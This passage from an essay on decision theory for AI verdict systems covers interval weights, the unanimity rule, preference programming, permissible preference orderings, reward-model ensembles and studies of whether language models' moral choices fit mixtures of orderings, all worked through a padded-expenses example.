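With simple bounds like these, the worst corner is easy to find by hand. Setting every value at its lower bound uses 0.7 of the weight. The remaining 0.3 goes to the values on which Report compares worst with Silence. Care gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper bound, and fairness gets the last 0.1. For more complicated restrictions, the worst corner can be found by *linear programming*, a standard technique for minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) describes both the corner method and the mathematical programme. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) applies a similar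 test when the input is a person's known preferences. It ranks a new pair only if all value functions of a given form that fit those preferences agree.

The arithmetic is shorter if honesty and fairness again share the rest of the weight equally, so that only c varies. The region is then a line segment, so it is enough to check each pair at both ends.

| Pair | Lead of the first option | At c = 0.3 | At c = 0.5 | Better option |
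|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, Talk | 30 − 80c | 6 | −10 | unranked |
| Report, Advice | 21 − 55c | 4.5 | −6.5 | unranked |
| Talk, Advice | 25c − 9 | −1.5 | 3.5 | unranked |
| Report, Silence | 65 − 105c | 33.5 | 12.5 | Report |
| Talk, Silence | 35 − 25c | 27.5 | 22.5 | Talk |
| Advice, Silence | 44 − 50c | 29 | 19 | Advice |

The range ranks three of the six pairs, while dominance ranked only one. The same three options remain, but the range distinguishes the pair Advice and Silence, in which one option is plainly better, from the pair Report and Talk, in which neither is.

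If care's weight lies between 0.4 and 0.5, all six pairs are ranked, with Talk first, then Advice, Report and Silence. If it can be anything from 0 to 1, the only ranking left is Talk above Silence, which is the Pareto result. Narrowing a range can add rankings but never reverse one, because a lead that holds across the whole range also holds across every part of it.

Over the full range of weights, Report with help leads Report by 10c, which is zero when care has no weight, so a strict reading of the rule would leave that pair unranked. The decision analysts Ahti Salo and Raimo Hämäläinen avoid this in *Preference Programming*, a review of methods that work with ranges. They require the better option to be at least as good at every admissible weighting and strictly better at some. With this definition, leaving all the weights free gives exactly Pareto dominance.

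Letting c range from 0.3 to 0.5 also reproduces the small-improvement pattern. Report with help scores three to five points higher than Report throughout the range. It scores nine points higher than Talk at c = 0.3 but five points lower at c = 0.5, so those two stay unranked, as do Report and Talk.

Unlike dominance, this rule takes into account the size of the improvement. Once the help raises the care score above 50, Report with help beats Talk at every weight in the range. At a care score of 79, where dominance still does not rank the two options, Report with help leads by at least 14.5 points.

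Ranges of weights also limit how much a trivial value can affect the ranking. If sparing the employee an awkward afternoon gets at most 0.05 of the weight and the other values share the rest as before, Talk still beats Silence by more than 18 points.

### Ranges of totals lose information

A program can also use interval weights to compute the lowest and highest total for each option. The total runs from 57.5 to 68.5 for Report and from 62.5 to 71.5 for Report with help. The ranges overlap, so a user who compares them might conclude that neither option is clearly better, even though Report with help is ahead at every weight.

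The overlap arises because the comparison uses different weights for the two options. Report reaches 68.5 only when c = 0.3, and Report with help falls to 62.5 only when c = 0.5, so no admissible weighting produces both totals. Care must have the same weight for both options, but computing a separate range for each ignores this. The unanimity rule accounts for it by computing the difference between the two totals at each weighting, then finding the smallest difference.

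For the four original options, the two methods happen to agree when c lies between 0.3 and 0.5. When c can be anything from 0 to 1, Talk's total ranges from 55 to 80 and Silence's from 20 to 70. These ranges also overlap, so comparing them doesn't rank Talk above Silence, even though Talk dominates Silence.

Another approach turns the overlap into a number. *A theoretical look at ordinal classification methods based on comparing actions* (2021) describes interval weighted sums in which x counts as at least as good as y if a possibility index is 0.5 or more. The usual formula subtracts y's lowest total from x's highest, divides by the combined width of the two ranges, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For Report with help against Report, this gives 14/20 = 0.7, which suggests some doubt where there is none. The indices in the two directions add up to 1, so at least one always reaches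 0.5 and every pair is ranked. A higher threshold can leave pairs open, but the comparison still ignores the fact that both options share the same weights.

### Turning judgments into ranges

Users of a verdict system will rarely think of weights as decimals. Salo and Hämäläinen's *Preference Assessment by Imprecise Ratio Statements* (1992) introduced PAIRS, a method that lets people say instead how many times as much one value counts as another, with either a single number or a range. If the employee says that care counts at least as much as honesty but at most twice as much, and honesty and fairness have equal weights, then c lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Each limit on a ratio is a linear constraint, so linear programming can handle it.

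PAIRS also accepts ranges for the scores. The check then compares the lowest scores of the leading option with the highest scores of the other. If every score in the example could be five points too high or too low, each lead would shrink by at most ten points, because the weights add up to 1. All three options would still beat Silence. But Report with help would no longer beat Report, since the program would treat their honesty and fairness scores as varying separately. *Value of agreement in decision analysis* remedies this by adding the constraint that one option scores at least as high as another on a given value, whatever the exact scores are.

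Salo and Hämäläinen call such methods "preference programming" and list several kinds of statement that the methods accept. A person may say that one value counts at least as much as another, that it counts more by some minimum amount, or that its weight lies between two bounds. Some of these statements settle little. "Care counts at least as much as fairness" implies only that c is at least 1/3, which on its own ranks no pair beyond Talk and Silence. "Care counts at least as much as honesty and fairness together" also contains no number, but it implies that c is at least 1/2, so Talk beats all three other options.

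People can also compare whole options. Suppose the employee is sure only that asking for advice is at least as good as reporting. Then 55c ≥ 21, so c is at least 0.382, and at any such weight Talk beats both Report and Advice, even though the employee's judgment didn't involve Talk. Inferences like this can save effort because, as *Preference programming through approximate ratio comparisons* reports, the best option usually emerges before a person has made every possible comparison. They can also surprise a user, who may then want to take back the original judgment.

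Statements can also contradict each other. If care counts one to two times as much as honesty, and honesty counts half to two times as much as fairness, then care must count between half and four times as much as fairness. If someone then says care counts five times as much as fairness, no set of weights fits all three statements. A program can show the implied limits before each new question, or ask the person to revise a statement afterwards. According to Salo and Hämäläinen, narrower ranges produce more rankings but also more contradictions.

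Grouping values under headings also changes the form of imprecision that people can express, as Mustajoki (2012) points out in *Effects of imprecise weighting in hierarchical preference programming*. For example, a program that first asks people to weigh care against "integrity", and then to divide integrity between honesty and fairness, collects different bounds from one that asks them to weigh all three side by side.

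### What a range stands for

The same pair of bounds can mean different things. A user may state a wide range because she hasn't finished thinking. Salo and Hämäläinen call this information "incomplete", since further statements could in principle complete it. But on the views of hard choices that deny completeness, the judge in the small-improvement case has nothing left to find out. The calculation is the same in both situations, but asking more questions helps only in the first.

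A range can also come from disagreement between people. If a company's employees weight care between 0.3 and 0.5, the unanimity rule ranks exactly the pairs on which they all agree, given the scores, so any one employee can veto a ranking. If another employee gives care a weight of 0.7, Report no longer beats Silence, because Silence scores higher once the weight on care passes 0.619. Trimming the extreme answers would solve this problem, but somebody would have to justify leaving those people out.

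The easiest way for a developer to get a range is to ask a language model twenty times how much care should count and take the lowest and highest answers as bounds. This measures how unstable the answers are, not how much weight care deserves. A model that answers 0.4 every time would produce a range of zero width without showing that 0.4 is right. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's output more random, would probably widen the range, and asking more times could widen it but never narrow it, although neither changes how much care should count. Wasson and colleagues found that swapping the order of two violations often changed a model's ranking, so a range built this way could consist largely of such effects. A developer can use the range as a warning that a total is unreliable, but it gives no reason to think that two options are hard to compare.

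### A judge that starts with ranges and ends with one score

A model's confidence in its own answers raises a similar problem. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) presents DualJudge, a system that judges which of two chatbot answers is better and uses the model's confidence to set ranges. It uses the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which derives weights from statements about how many times as important one criterion is as another.

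The judge model compares the criteria in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9 and rates its confidence in each comparison. The system turns each comparison into a *fuzzy number* with a low, a middle and a high value, then moves the outer values towards the middle in proportion to the confidence. For example, if "three times as important" starts as 2, 3 and 4, a confidence of 0.5 narrows it to 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The system combines these numbers into a fuzzy weight for each criterion, averages the three values of each weight, and rescales the averages to add up to 1. This gives one exact weight per criterion and one score per answer. The system then mixes this score with the model's direct overall rating, giving the weighted score more influence when the comparisons are consistent with each other.

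He and colleagues tested the system on JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs, each with one answer known to be better. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with scores from 1 to 10, for direct rating and for the version of DualJudge that uses ordinary exact comparisons.

| Judge model | Direct rating | DualJudge, exact comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.83 | 76.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.81 | 82.10 |
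| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.70 | 84.07 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.38 | 87.19 |

The weaker models gained six or seven points and the strongest gained nothing. (The paper's text counts the last row as a gain of 0.19 points, but its table shows a loss.)

Most of this improvement comes from splitting the judgment into criteria and mixing two scores. Replacing exact weights with fuzzy ones, without the direct rating, isolates the effect of ranges. This raised accuracy from 81.44 to 83.55 percent for Qwen3.5-9B on the ten-point scale, and from 75.48 to 76.45 percent for gpt-oss-20b on a five-point scale. These gains amount to about 13 and 6 answers out of 620, so they are weak evidence that ranges help.

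It is also unclear why fuzzy numbers would help in this design. He and colleagues suggest that they let the system give less weight to unreliable judgments. But a wide range (2, 3, 4) and a narrow one (2.5, 3, 3.5) both average 3, so confidence affects the final weights only when the ranges are lopsided, as they become when the system inverts "three times as important" to "a third as important". The scale may also distort the weights. Salo and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, warned that the upper limit and fixed steps of any such ratio scale have undesirable effects. If care counts five times as much as honesty and honesty five times as much as fairness, care should count 25 times as much as fairness, but the scale only goes up to 9.

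DualJudge's main limitation for hard choices is that it replaces the ranges with averages before comparing anything. *Interval-valued Value Functions from Uncertain Preferences* (2025) argues more generally that reducing interval judgments to one numerical scale loses information. JudgeBench can't reveal this loss because every pair is constructed to have one better answer. A developer could instead keep the low and high values as bounds on the ratios and apply the unanimity rule, as in PAIRS, though the bounds would still reflect only the model's stated confidence.

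### What comparisons reveal about a person with several priorities

A system can try to learn weights from a person's choices between options instead of asking about them. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) examine what such choices can reveal when someone has several priorities that may conflict.

Their model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. Take c = 0.375. Report leads Talk by 30 points on both honesty and fairness, which gives it 18.75 in weighted evidence. Talk leads by 50 points on care, which also gives it 18.75. A person is in *conflict* when the gap between the two sums is less than some share t of their total and the total is large enough to matter. If t is 0.25, Report and Talk are in conflict, and so are Report with help and Talk, where the sums are 18.75 and 15. The choice between Report with help and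 Report is clear, because all the evidence is on one side. One exact weighting therefore gives all three of the judge's verdicts, which no fixed margin between totals could do at that weight.

This works because the conflict rule is equivalent to a range of weights. An option is clearly better when the evidence for it is at least (1 + t)/(1 − t) times the evidence against it, or 5/3 times when t = 0.25. The option must therefore stay ahead even if every value that counts against it gains two thirds in weight while the others stay the same. This is the unanimity rule applied to weights that can shift by a factor of up to 5/3 relative to one another. For the employee, care's weight can then range from about 0.26 to 0.5.

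The equivalence also lets us estimate how the share of pairs that ranges can rank changes with the number of values. If scores are random, independent and evenly spread, and equal weights can shift by the same factor of 5/3, a normal approximation gives about 58 percent of pairs ranked with eight values and 37 percent with twenty. The share therefore falls as the list grows, but much more slowly than with dominance.

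In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided made learning faster. The employee's case illustrates why. Suppose t is known but c is not. If the employee chooses Report, c is at most 0.26, and if she chooses Talk, it is at least 0.5. If she says she can't decide, her answer gives both a lower and an upper bound on c.

The simulated people had weights on five priorities. After 100 questions at one moderate level of indecision (0.4 for both thresholds), the total error in the weights was 0.014 out of a possible 2 for a learner that used undecided answers, 0.16 for an idealised learner that received only definite answers, and 0.34 for one that discarded undecided answers. Separating conflict from indifference made almost no further difference.

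These results assume that people report their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people might overreport it to avoid the effort of deciding. There is some evidence that the indecision is real. When Flanigan and Si coded 20 interviews about who should receive a kidney, they found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18.

Flanigan and Si's other main result is that comparisons within single cases may reveal nothing about priorities that concern how a rule treats many cases together. Suppose a rule must give out two goods, one at a time, to two people, and someone cares almost only about equality. Asked who should get the first good, she has no reason to favour either person, because the answer depends on who gets the second. If one of the two is her relative and she also cares slightly about family, that small priority decides every answer. A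 learner fitted only to her answers will put all the weight on family and give both goods to her relative. Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases no number of comparisons can identify the weight of equality.

Fairness in the employee's case may be partly like this. If fairness means treating padded claims alike, then what it requires depends on what happened to other employees who padded theirs. A range for fairness that a system learned from choices within single cases could then be narrow but wrong. Asking people to name their priorities first, as Flanigan and Si propose, reduces this risk, although someone must still translate those priorities into scores.

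### Are exact bounds any better than exact weights?

One objection to all these methods is that 0.3 and 0.5 are exact numbers too. In the 2004 version of *Preference Programming*, Salo and Hämäläinen themselves observe that a person has to specify two exact numbers to define one interval. If nobody can justify 0.375 as care's weight, it seems nobody can justify 0.3 as its lower bound either.

The objection is right about the numbers, but it matters only if small changes in the bounds change the result. In the example they mostly don't, since the same three pairs are ranked for any lower bound below 0.36 and any upper bound from 0.39 to 0.61. By contrast, moving a single weight from 1/3 to 0.4 reversed the order of the top three options.

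Errors in the bounds are also less serious than errors in exact weights. Two designers who choose different exact weights can rank the same pair in opposite directions. This can't happen if they choose ranges that share at least one weighting, because both rankings would have to hold at that weighting. At worst, one designer ranks a pair that the other leaves open.

The objection still applies near a switching point. If the upper bound is 0.5, Report and Talk are unranked with a lower bound of 0.37, but Talk is better with a lower bound of 0.38. No argument about care could justify choosing one of these lower bounds over the other. If Broome is right that the problem is vagueness, there is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable weights, so any bound is more precise than the distinction it is meant to mark.

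A verdict system could avoid fixed bounds by reporting the factor by which the weights can shift before a ranking fails. This factor is the evidence for the better option divided by the evidence against it. Starting from c = 0.375, Report's lead over Silence holds until the weight on the other side has grown by a factor of 2.7, and Advice's lead holds until it has grown by a factor of 12. Talk's lead never fails. The factor is easy to compute for any number of values, and users can decide how large it must be, but it depends on the starting weights. From equal weights, the factor for Report over Silence would be 3.25, so the ranking would just withstand a threefold difference in opinion, while from c = 0.375 it falls just short. The ranking of Advice over Silence withstands that difference easily.

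## What does a set of whole weightings express that ranges do not?

Separate ranges for honesty, care and fairness allow every combination of weights that fits the bounds and adds up to 1. Moral outlooks are usually more specific than that. Suppose two people at the company are thinking about the padded expenses. One puts honesty ahead of everything else, while the other cares mainly about how people treat each other and so gives a lot of weight to both care and fairness.

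| Outlook | Honesty | Care | Fairness | Report | Talk | Advice | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 64 | 37.5 |
| Treatment of others | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56 | 66 | 64 | 45 |

If only these two weightings are admissible, the unanimity rule ranks four of the six pairs. Talk beats Advice, and all three active options beat Silence.

A program that stored only the lowest and highest weight for each value would also allow honesty at 0.25, care at 0.35 and fairness at 0.4. Under that weighting, Advice scores one point higher than Talk, so the pair becomes unranked. Neither person holds that weighting, which takes its low weight for care from one person and its high weight for fairness from the other.

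Extra linear limits could exclude this combination, since a statement about the ratio of two weights already links them. But a set can also contain a few separate outlooks without allowing the weightings between them, and it can include rules that are not weighted sums. For example, a third person might judge each option by its lowest score, because she thinks no value should suffer too much. Advice then comes first with 64, ahead of Talk with 50, Report with 30 and Silence with 20. Under a weighted sum with equal weights for honesty and fairness, no weight for care puts Advice first. Adding her rule to the two outlooks removes the ranking of Talk over Advice.

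### Why only the extreme weightings matter

For weighted sums, it makes no difference to any pair whether the compromises between two outlooks are admissible too. Suppose the weighting w takes a share p of its weights from weighting a and the rest from weighting b. One option's lead L over another is linear in the weights, so

L(w) = p × L(a) + (1 − p) × L(b).

If one option leads another under two weightings, it also leads under every mixture of them. Talk leads Advice by 1.5 points under the first weighting and by 2 under the second, so it leads by 1.75 under an equal mixture of the two.

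Whether all the weightings in the set rank a pair the same way therefore depends only on the *extreme* ones, those that are not mixtures of other admissible weightings. Checking the corners of a region of weights works for the same reason. A program can ignore every weighting that lies between others, which reduces the computation.

Unanimity also gives the most unusual members of the set all the influence. Adding twenty outlooks that each mix the two in the table would change nothing, but adding one that gives care 95 percent of the weight would remove the rankings of Report over Silence and Advice over Silence. Because unanimity ignores how many people hold a view, admitting one outlier can matter more than all the other decisions about membership.

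The shortcut does not cover a rule like the lowest-score rule, which a program has to check separately because it is not linear in any weights. The shortcut can also fail with three or more options, because compromises can affect which one comes first even though they don't affect comparisons between pairs.

### Every partial order comes from some set of rankings

Any partial order on a finite list of options can be expressed by a set of complete rankings that all agree on exactly the pairs the partial order ranks.

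The proof uses linear extensions, the complete rankings consistent with a partial order. Take an unranked pair, x and y. Placing x above y can't create a cycle, because that would require y to be above x already. So at least one extension has x above y, and by the same argument another has y above x. The extensions as a whole therefore disagree about every unranked pair and agree about the rest. (Options that the partial order treats as equal share a place in every ranking.)

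Pareto dominance ranks only Talk over Silence. Of the twelve complete rankings consistent with this, two are enough to reproduce it:

- Report, Advice, Talk, Silence
- Talk, Silence, Advice, Report

They agree that Talk is above Silence and disagree about the other five pairs. Mathematicians call the smallest number of rankings needed to define a partial order its *dimension*, which here is two.

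The second ranking, which puts Silence above Report and Advice, is included to make the construction work, and nobody has to find it reasonable. So the theorem doesn't show that reasonable people could disagree whenever two options are unranked. It also doesn't guarantee that the rankings are weighted sums of the given scores. For example, a partial order with Silence above Talk consists of the comparisons shared by some set of rankings, but no set of positive weights produces it.

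Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version for uncertain outcomes in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004). Their options are *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The standard theory gives each outcome one number, its utility u, and ranks lotteries by average utility. It derives this from a few assumptions, including completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok drop completeness but keep transitivity, a continuity condition, and *independence*, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. The result is a set U of utility functions. Lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when

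E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the average utility of p.

Suppose talking to the friend leads either to a confession or to a cover-up, while the outcome of reporting is certain. Two utility functions both give the confession 100 and the cover-up 0, but one gives the report 80 and the other 30. If the chance of a confession is above 80 percent, both rank talking higher, and if it is below 30 percent, both rank reporting higher. In between, their rankings differ. Learning more about the friend could therefore settle the case without anyone changing their values.

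### Why a range for each option is not enough

Ranges could also describe the options instead of the weights, as the philosopher Joshua Gert proposed for value in general. On his view, each thing has a range of strengths with which a rational person may prefer it, and x is better than y if the weakest permissible preference for x is stronger than the strongest permissible one for y.

Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, shows that ranges cannot represent some ordinary judgments. His example uses trips to Australia and South Africa, each with or without a $100 bonus. The example carries over to the employee if we add an option, Talk with a loan, in which she also lends the friend the money to repay the company. Report with help is better than Report, and Talk with a loan is better than Talk. Suppose, however, that Report with help is not better than Talk, and Talk with a loan is not better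 than Report.

Suppose Report's range reaches at least as high as Talk's. The range of Report with help lies entirely above Report's, so it also lies entirely above Talk's, and Report with help is better than Talk after all. If Talk's range reaches higher, the same reasoning makes Talk with a loan better than Report. Either way, one of the improvements must make its option better than the other.

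The case is easy to express with two weightings. Suppose "Talk with a loan" scores 60/90/50, and care's weight is either 0.3 or 0.5, with the remaining weight split equally among the other values.

| Care's weight | Report | Report with help | Talk | Talk with a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 72.5 |

Each improved option beats its plain version in both rows, but every comparison between a form of reporting and a form of talking has a different result in each row.

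Under a looser rule, x is better than y if both ends of its range are higher than y's. This rule combines only two rankings, one by the lower ends and one by the upper ends. Rabinowicz gives an example of six items, differing slightly on three attributes, whose order has dimension three, meaning that at least three rankings are needed to reproduce it. No assignment of ranges can therefore reproduce that order, even under the looser rule.

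### Preferences that a reasonable person may have

Rabinowicz uses a class of permissible preference orderings instead of ranges. He starts from the idea that x is better than y if rationality requires preferring x to y. Rationality sometimes permits more than one attitude, and the class contains every ordering of the options that a rational person who knows them well may have. These orderings must be transitive but need not be complete. An ordering has a *gap* at a pair of options if it contains neither a preference nor indifference between them.

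| Relation between x and y | Condition on the permissible orderings |
|---|---|
| x is better | all prefer x |
| Equally good | all are indifferent |
| On a par | at least one prefers x and at least one prefers y |
| Incomparable | all have a gap |
| Weakly incomparable | at least one has a gap |

Someone who is indifferent is equally ready to take either option, while someone with a gap sees reasons on both sides and has not balanced them. She may still choose if she has to, but the conflict between her reasons remains.

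This separates parity from incomparability, which the judge's three verdicts on reporting and talking could not do. If Report and Talk are on a par, one reasonable person may prefer Report and another may prefer Talk. If they are incomparable, it is not reasonable to prefer either one or to be indifferent. Rabinowicz leaves open whether incomparable options of the same kind exist. His most promising example is from *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother must decide which of her children to save, but he suspects that a preference there may be morally impermissible rather than irrational.

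A verdict system whose members are all weighted sums can represent two options as on a par but never as incomparable, because a weighted sum compares every pair of options. To represent incomparability, the system would need members that leave some pairs uncompared, such as an outlook that does not weigh loyalty to a friend against honesty.

A set of whole weightings can express the view that either of two opposing preferences is reasonable but indifference is not. A range for care from 0.3 to 0.5 cannot express this about Report and Talk, because it contains 0.375, at which they tie. A set containing only 0.3 and 0.5 can, because it leaves that weight out. Counting every combination of preference, indifference and gaps gives fifteen possible relations between two options, and this view fits two of them, which differ only in whether a gap is permissible. Rabinowicz considers ruling both out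 by requiring that indifference is permissible whenever the two opposing preferences are. He hesitates because of a counterexample from the philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell, in which people may prefer analytic to continental philosophy or the reverse, but it seems irrational for someone who knows both to be indifferent.

A set also contains information that a list of ranked and unranked pairs loses. These two sets both leave Report, Talk and Advice unranked against one another:

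| First set | Second set |
|---|---|
| Report, Advice, Talk | Talk, Advice, Report |
| Report, Talk, Advice | Talk, Report, Advice |
| Advice, Talk, Report | Advice, Report, Talk |

In the first set Talk never comes first, and in the second Report never does. A system that stored only the pairs could not distinguish the two sets.

Rabinowicz insists that the orderings are preferences, not judgments about which option is better. Chang had proposed a similar model that used legitimate evaluations. Rabinowicz objects that if two things are on a par, an evaluation that ranks one as better is wrong, so it is hard to see how it could be legitimate. Opposing preferences don't have this problem. In a verdict system, each weighting in the set should therefore represent priorities a reasonable person may have. If the weightings are instead rival estimates of the one correct weighting, at most one of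 them is right, and their disagreement is ordinary uncertainty.

Rabinowicz admits that the model has a drawback. Many philosophers regard the transitivity of "better" as true by definition, but in this model it depends on the less certain claim that every permissible preference is transitive. In a later article, *Value Relations Revisited*, Rabinowicz accepts that the model faces several objections and tries to meet them by redefining preference. A preference between two things now follows from how strongly a person favours each of them, rather than being a single attitude to the pair.

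### Nearly better

Unanimity leaves a pair of options unranked whether 99 of the set's 100 members agree on it or they split evenly. In population ethics, Hájek and Rabinowicz's *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* distinguishes these cases by degree, so that one option can be almost better than another.

Hájek and Rabinowicz apply this idea to a puzzle from Derek Parfit. A series of populations begins with excellent lives and, through changes that each look like an improvement, ends with a much larger population of lives barely worth living. If every step is better, the last population is better than the first, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that some steps are only "almost better", a relation that, unlike "better", is not transitive. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto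 principle*, regard the idea as a step forward but argue that avoiding the repugnant conclusion this way has serious drawbacks.

Relaxing the unanimity rule can make "better than" intransitive. Suppose one option counts as better than another when a large share of the system's members rank it higher. Take 100 options in a fixed order, and form 100 rankings by repeatedly moving the first option to the end. Each option is above the next in 99 of the rankings, and the last is above the first in 99 as well. A threshold of 99 percent therefore produces a cycle, and a long enough list produces one for any threshold below 100 percent. With three options and a simple majority, this is Condorcet's voting paradox, to which Hájek and Rabinowicz compare their case.

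Shares also depend on how the system spreads weightings across the range. If care's weight is spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, Report beats Talk in 37.5 percent of cases. If the ratio of care's weight to the remaining weight is spread evenly instead, over the same range of weights, Report wins in 30 percent. The unanimity rule avoids this problem because its result depends only on whether any member disagrees.

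### Several reward models in one agent

Wang turns the model of permissible orderings into a proposal for AI agents. An agent would contain several reward models, each a weighted sum with slightly different weights. If all the models give the same option the highest score, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the agent reports a hard choice.

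The size of the improvement needed to settle a hard choice depends on how far apart the weightings in the set are. Suppose care has a weight of 0.35 in one model and 0.4 in another. Report scores two points higher than Talk in the first model and two points lower in the second, so the choice counts as hard. Report with help scores higher than Talk in both, so adding help settles the choice. But if the second model's weight is 0.45, Report with help scores 1.5 points lower than Talk in that model, and the choice stays hard. Someone therefore has to know in advance that matching the thoughtful judge's verdicts requires the wider pair of weights.

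Wang acknowledges that the proposal is conceptual, does not test whether it is technically feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than one reward model. The proposal also assumes that the members represent permissible trade-offs, but includes no procedure for finding them. If a developer trained ten reward models on ten random samples of the same data, their disagreements would mostly reflect sampling error. The models would probably disagree about the scores as well as the weights. Giving the members "slightly different" weights is also a substantial moral assumption, because it excludes the case in which two distant outlooks are both reasonable.

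Wang contrasts the ensemble proposal with robust optimisation, an engineering method that guards against uncertainty about a model's numbers. Robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights and assumes that one of them is correct, whereas the ensemble uses a few exact weightings and doesn't assume that any of them is correct. Using a range instead of a few weightings doesn't change comparisons of two options, because the extreme weightings decide them in either case. But whether a correct weighting exists affects what an agent should do next, because if one exists, more evidence about it might resolve the choice.

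### Letting example judgments pick the members

Users can also define a set by comparing a few options they know well. Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński developed this approach, *robust ordinal regression*, in *Ordinal Regression Revisited* (2008). The program considers every value function of a chosen form that reproduces the user's judgments. Option x is *necessarily* preferred to y if all of these functions rate x at least as high as y, and *possibly* preferred if at least one does.

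Suppose the employee judges that Talk is at least as good as Report, and that Report with help is at least as good as Talk. If the program allows weighted sums in which honesty and fairness count equally, the first judgment requires c to be at least 0.375 and the second requires it to be at most 3/7, about 0.429. Talk beats Advice throughout that range, so this preference is necessary even though the employee never mentioned Advice. Report beats Advice at the lower end of the range and loses to it at the upper end, so each is possibly preferred to the other and the employee's judgments don't settle their order.

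The method usually allows a broader family of functions. Each score passes through a curve that may rise at any rate, and the program adds the results. The step from 50 to 64 on fairness can then add a lot to the total, and the step from 64 to 80 on care very little. Some of these functions satisfy both judgments and still put Advice above Talk, so Talk's lead is no longer necessary. Some rankings therefore depend on the form of function allowed, as well as on the user's judgments.

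Linear programming finds the smallest and largest lead of x over y among the functions that fit the judgments. If the smallest is not negative, x is necessarily preferred, and if the largest is not negative, x is possibly preferred. Each new judgment can only add necessary preferences or remove possible ones. If no function fits all the judgments, the user has to revise one of them or allow a broader family of functions.

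This gives the user control over membership without asking her for any numbers. But the set contains every weighting she hasn't ruled out yet, which may be more than she would accept on reflection. After two judgments, most open pairs are open because nobody has asked her about them. So "possibly preferred" does not mean "permissible to prefer", and a pair can stay open without the choice being hard.

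### Do models' choices look like draws from several orderings?

A developer might hope to find a set of outlooks already present in a language model. Its training text comes from many people with different values, so each of its answers might reflect one of several consistent orderings. Two 2026 studies tested this idea and reached different conclusions.

Wasson and colleagues tested it on the 60 sets of choices in which five models compared moral violations. Each set covered seven moral principles, which make 21 pairs. Seven principles can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and each ordering determines an answer for every pair. The researchers checked whether some mixture of these orderings would reproduce the model's 21 probabilities. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed, although in 36 sets the model's more likely answers all fit a single ordering. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek passed the mixture test in five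 of their twelve sets each, Grok in three, and Llama 4 and Gemini in none.

When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over its twelve sets, four of the five models passed, including Gemini. The average can fit a mixture even when the individual sets do not, and it must fit one if they all do, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. So a developer who pools answers from many prompts may find several coherent outlooks that no single set of answers contains.

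Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reached a more favourable result. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which pedestrian a driverless car should sacrifice, which joke is funnier, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the instructions and with the items in both orders.

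They first tested whether one ordering with random error could explain the answers. If so, a model that usually picks x over y and y over z should pick x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task, and still did so when the team analysed each wording and order separately. The team then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, each with its own random error and its own probability of choosing at random.

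To test the mixture, they hid one fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their answers from the rest. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for the pedestrians and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and the cities.

The two studies use "random utility" for different standards. Wasson and colleagues mean a mixture of orderings, while Chawla and colleagues mean a single ordering with noise. The table applies the three standards to invented probabilities for three options.

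| x over y | y over z | x over z | One weak ordering | One ordering with random error | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | fits | fails | fits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | fits | fails | fails |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | fails | fits |

The second row cannot be a mixture because at least 80 percent of the draws would have to put x above y and y above z, and every such draw also puts x above z.

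The studies also collected their answers differently. Chawla and colleagues counted sampled answers instead of reading probabilities off the first word-piece, and some of their models reasoned before answering. More important, Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture fits exactly, so a near miss counts as a failure, while Chawla and colleagues tested only whether several orderings predict better than one. Any choices that their mixture model can generate would pass the exact test, because random error and coin flips are also ways of drawing an ordering at random. Their result therefore shows that a mixture approximates the choices better than a single ordering does, but most sets of choices could still fail to fit any mixture exactly.

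The mixture model's estimates of the number of orderings are less reliable than its predictions. On the pedestrian task, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, but in simulations with known answers, the method worked well for up to four orderings and worse for five. For OLMo 3 7B, the effective number was 4.86 when ordering American cities, a task on which mixtures hardly improved prediction. The mixture model also doesn't account for the wording or order of a question, so some of its orderings may stem from differences between prompts.

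Even a well-supported ordering may not be admissible. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in population among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, though Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. These orderings are persistent mistakes, and nobody would treat them as reasonable views. The same method applied to human answers about the driverless car found one ordering, with 59 percent of the weight, that protects children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 percent, that protects doctors and executives at the expense of those groups. The second ordering doesn't become a reasonable priority for a verdict system because many people answer this way.

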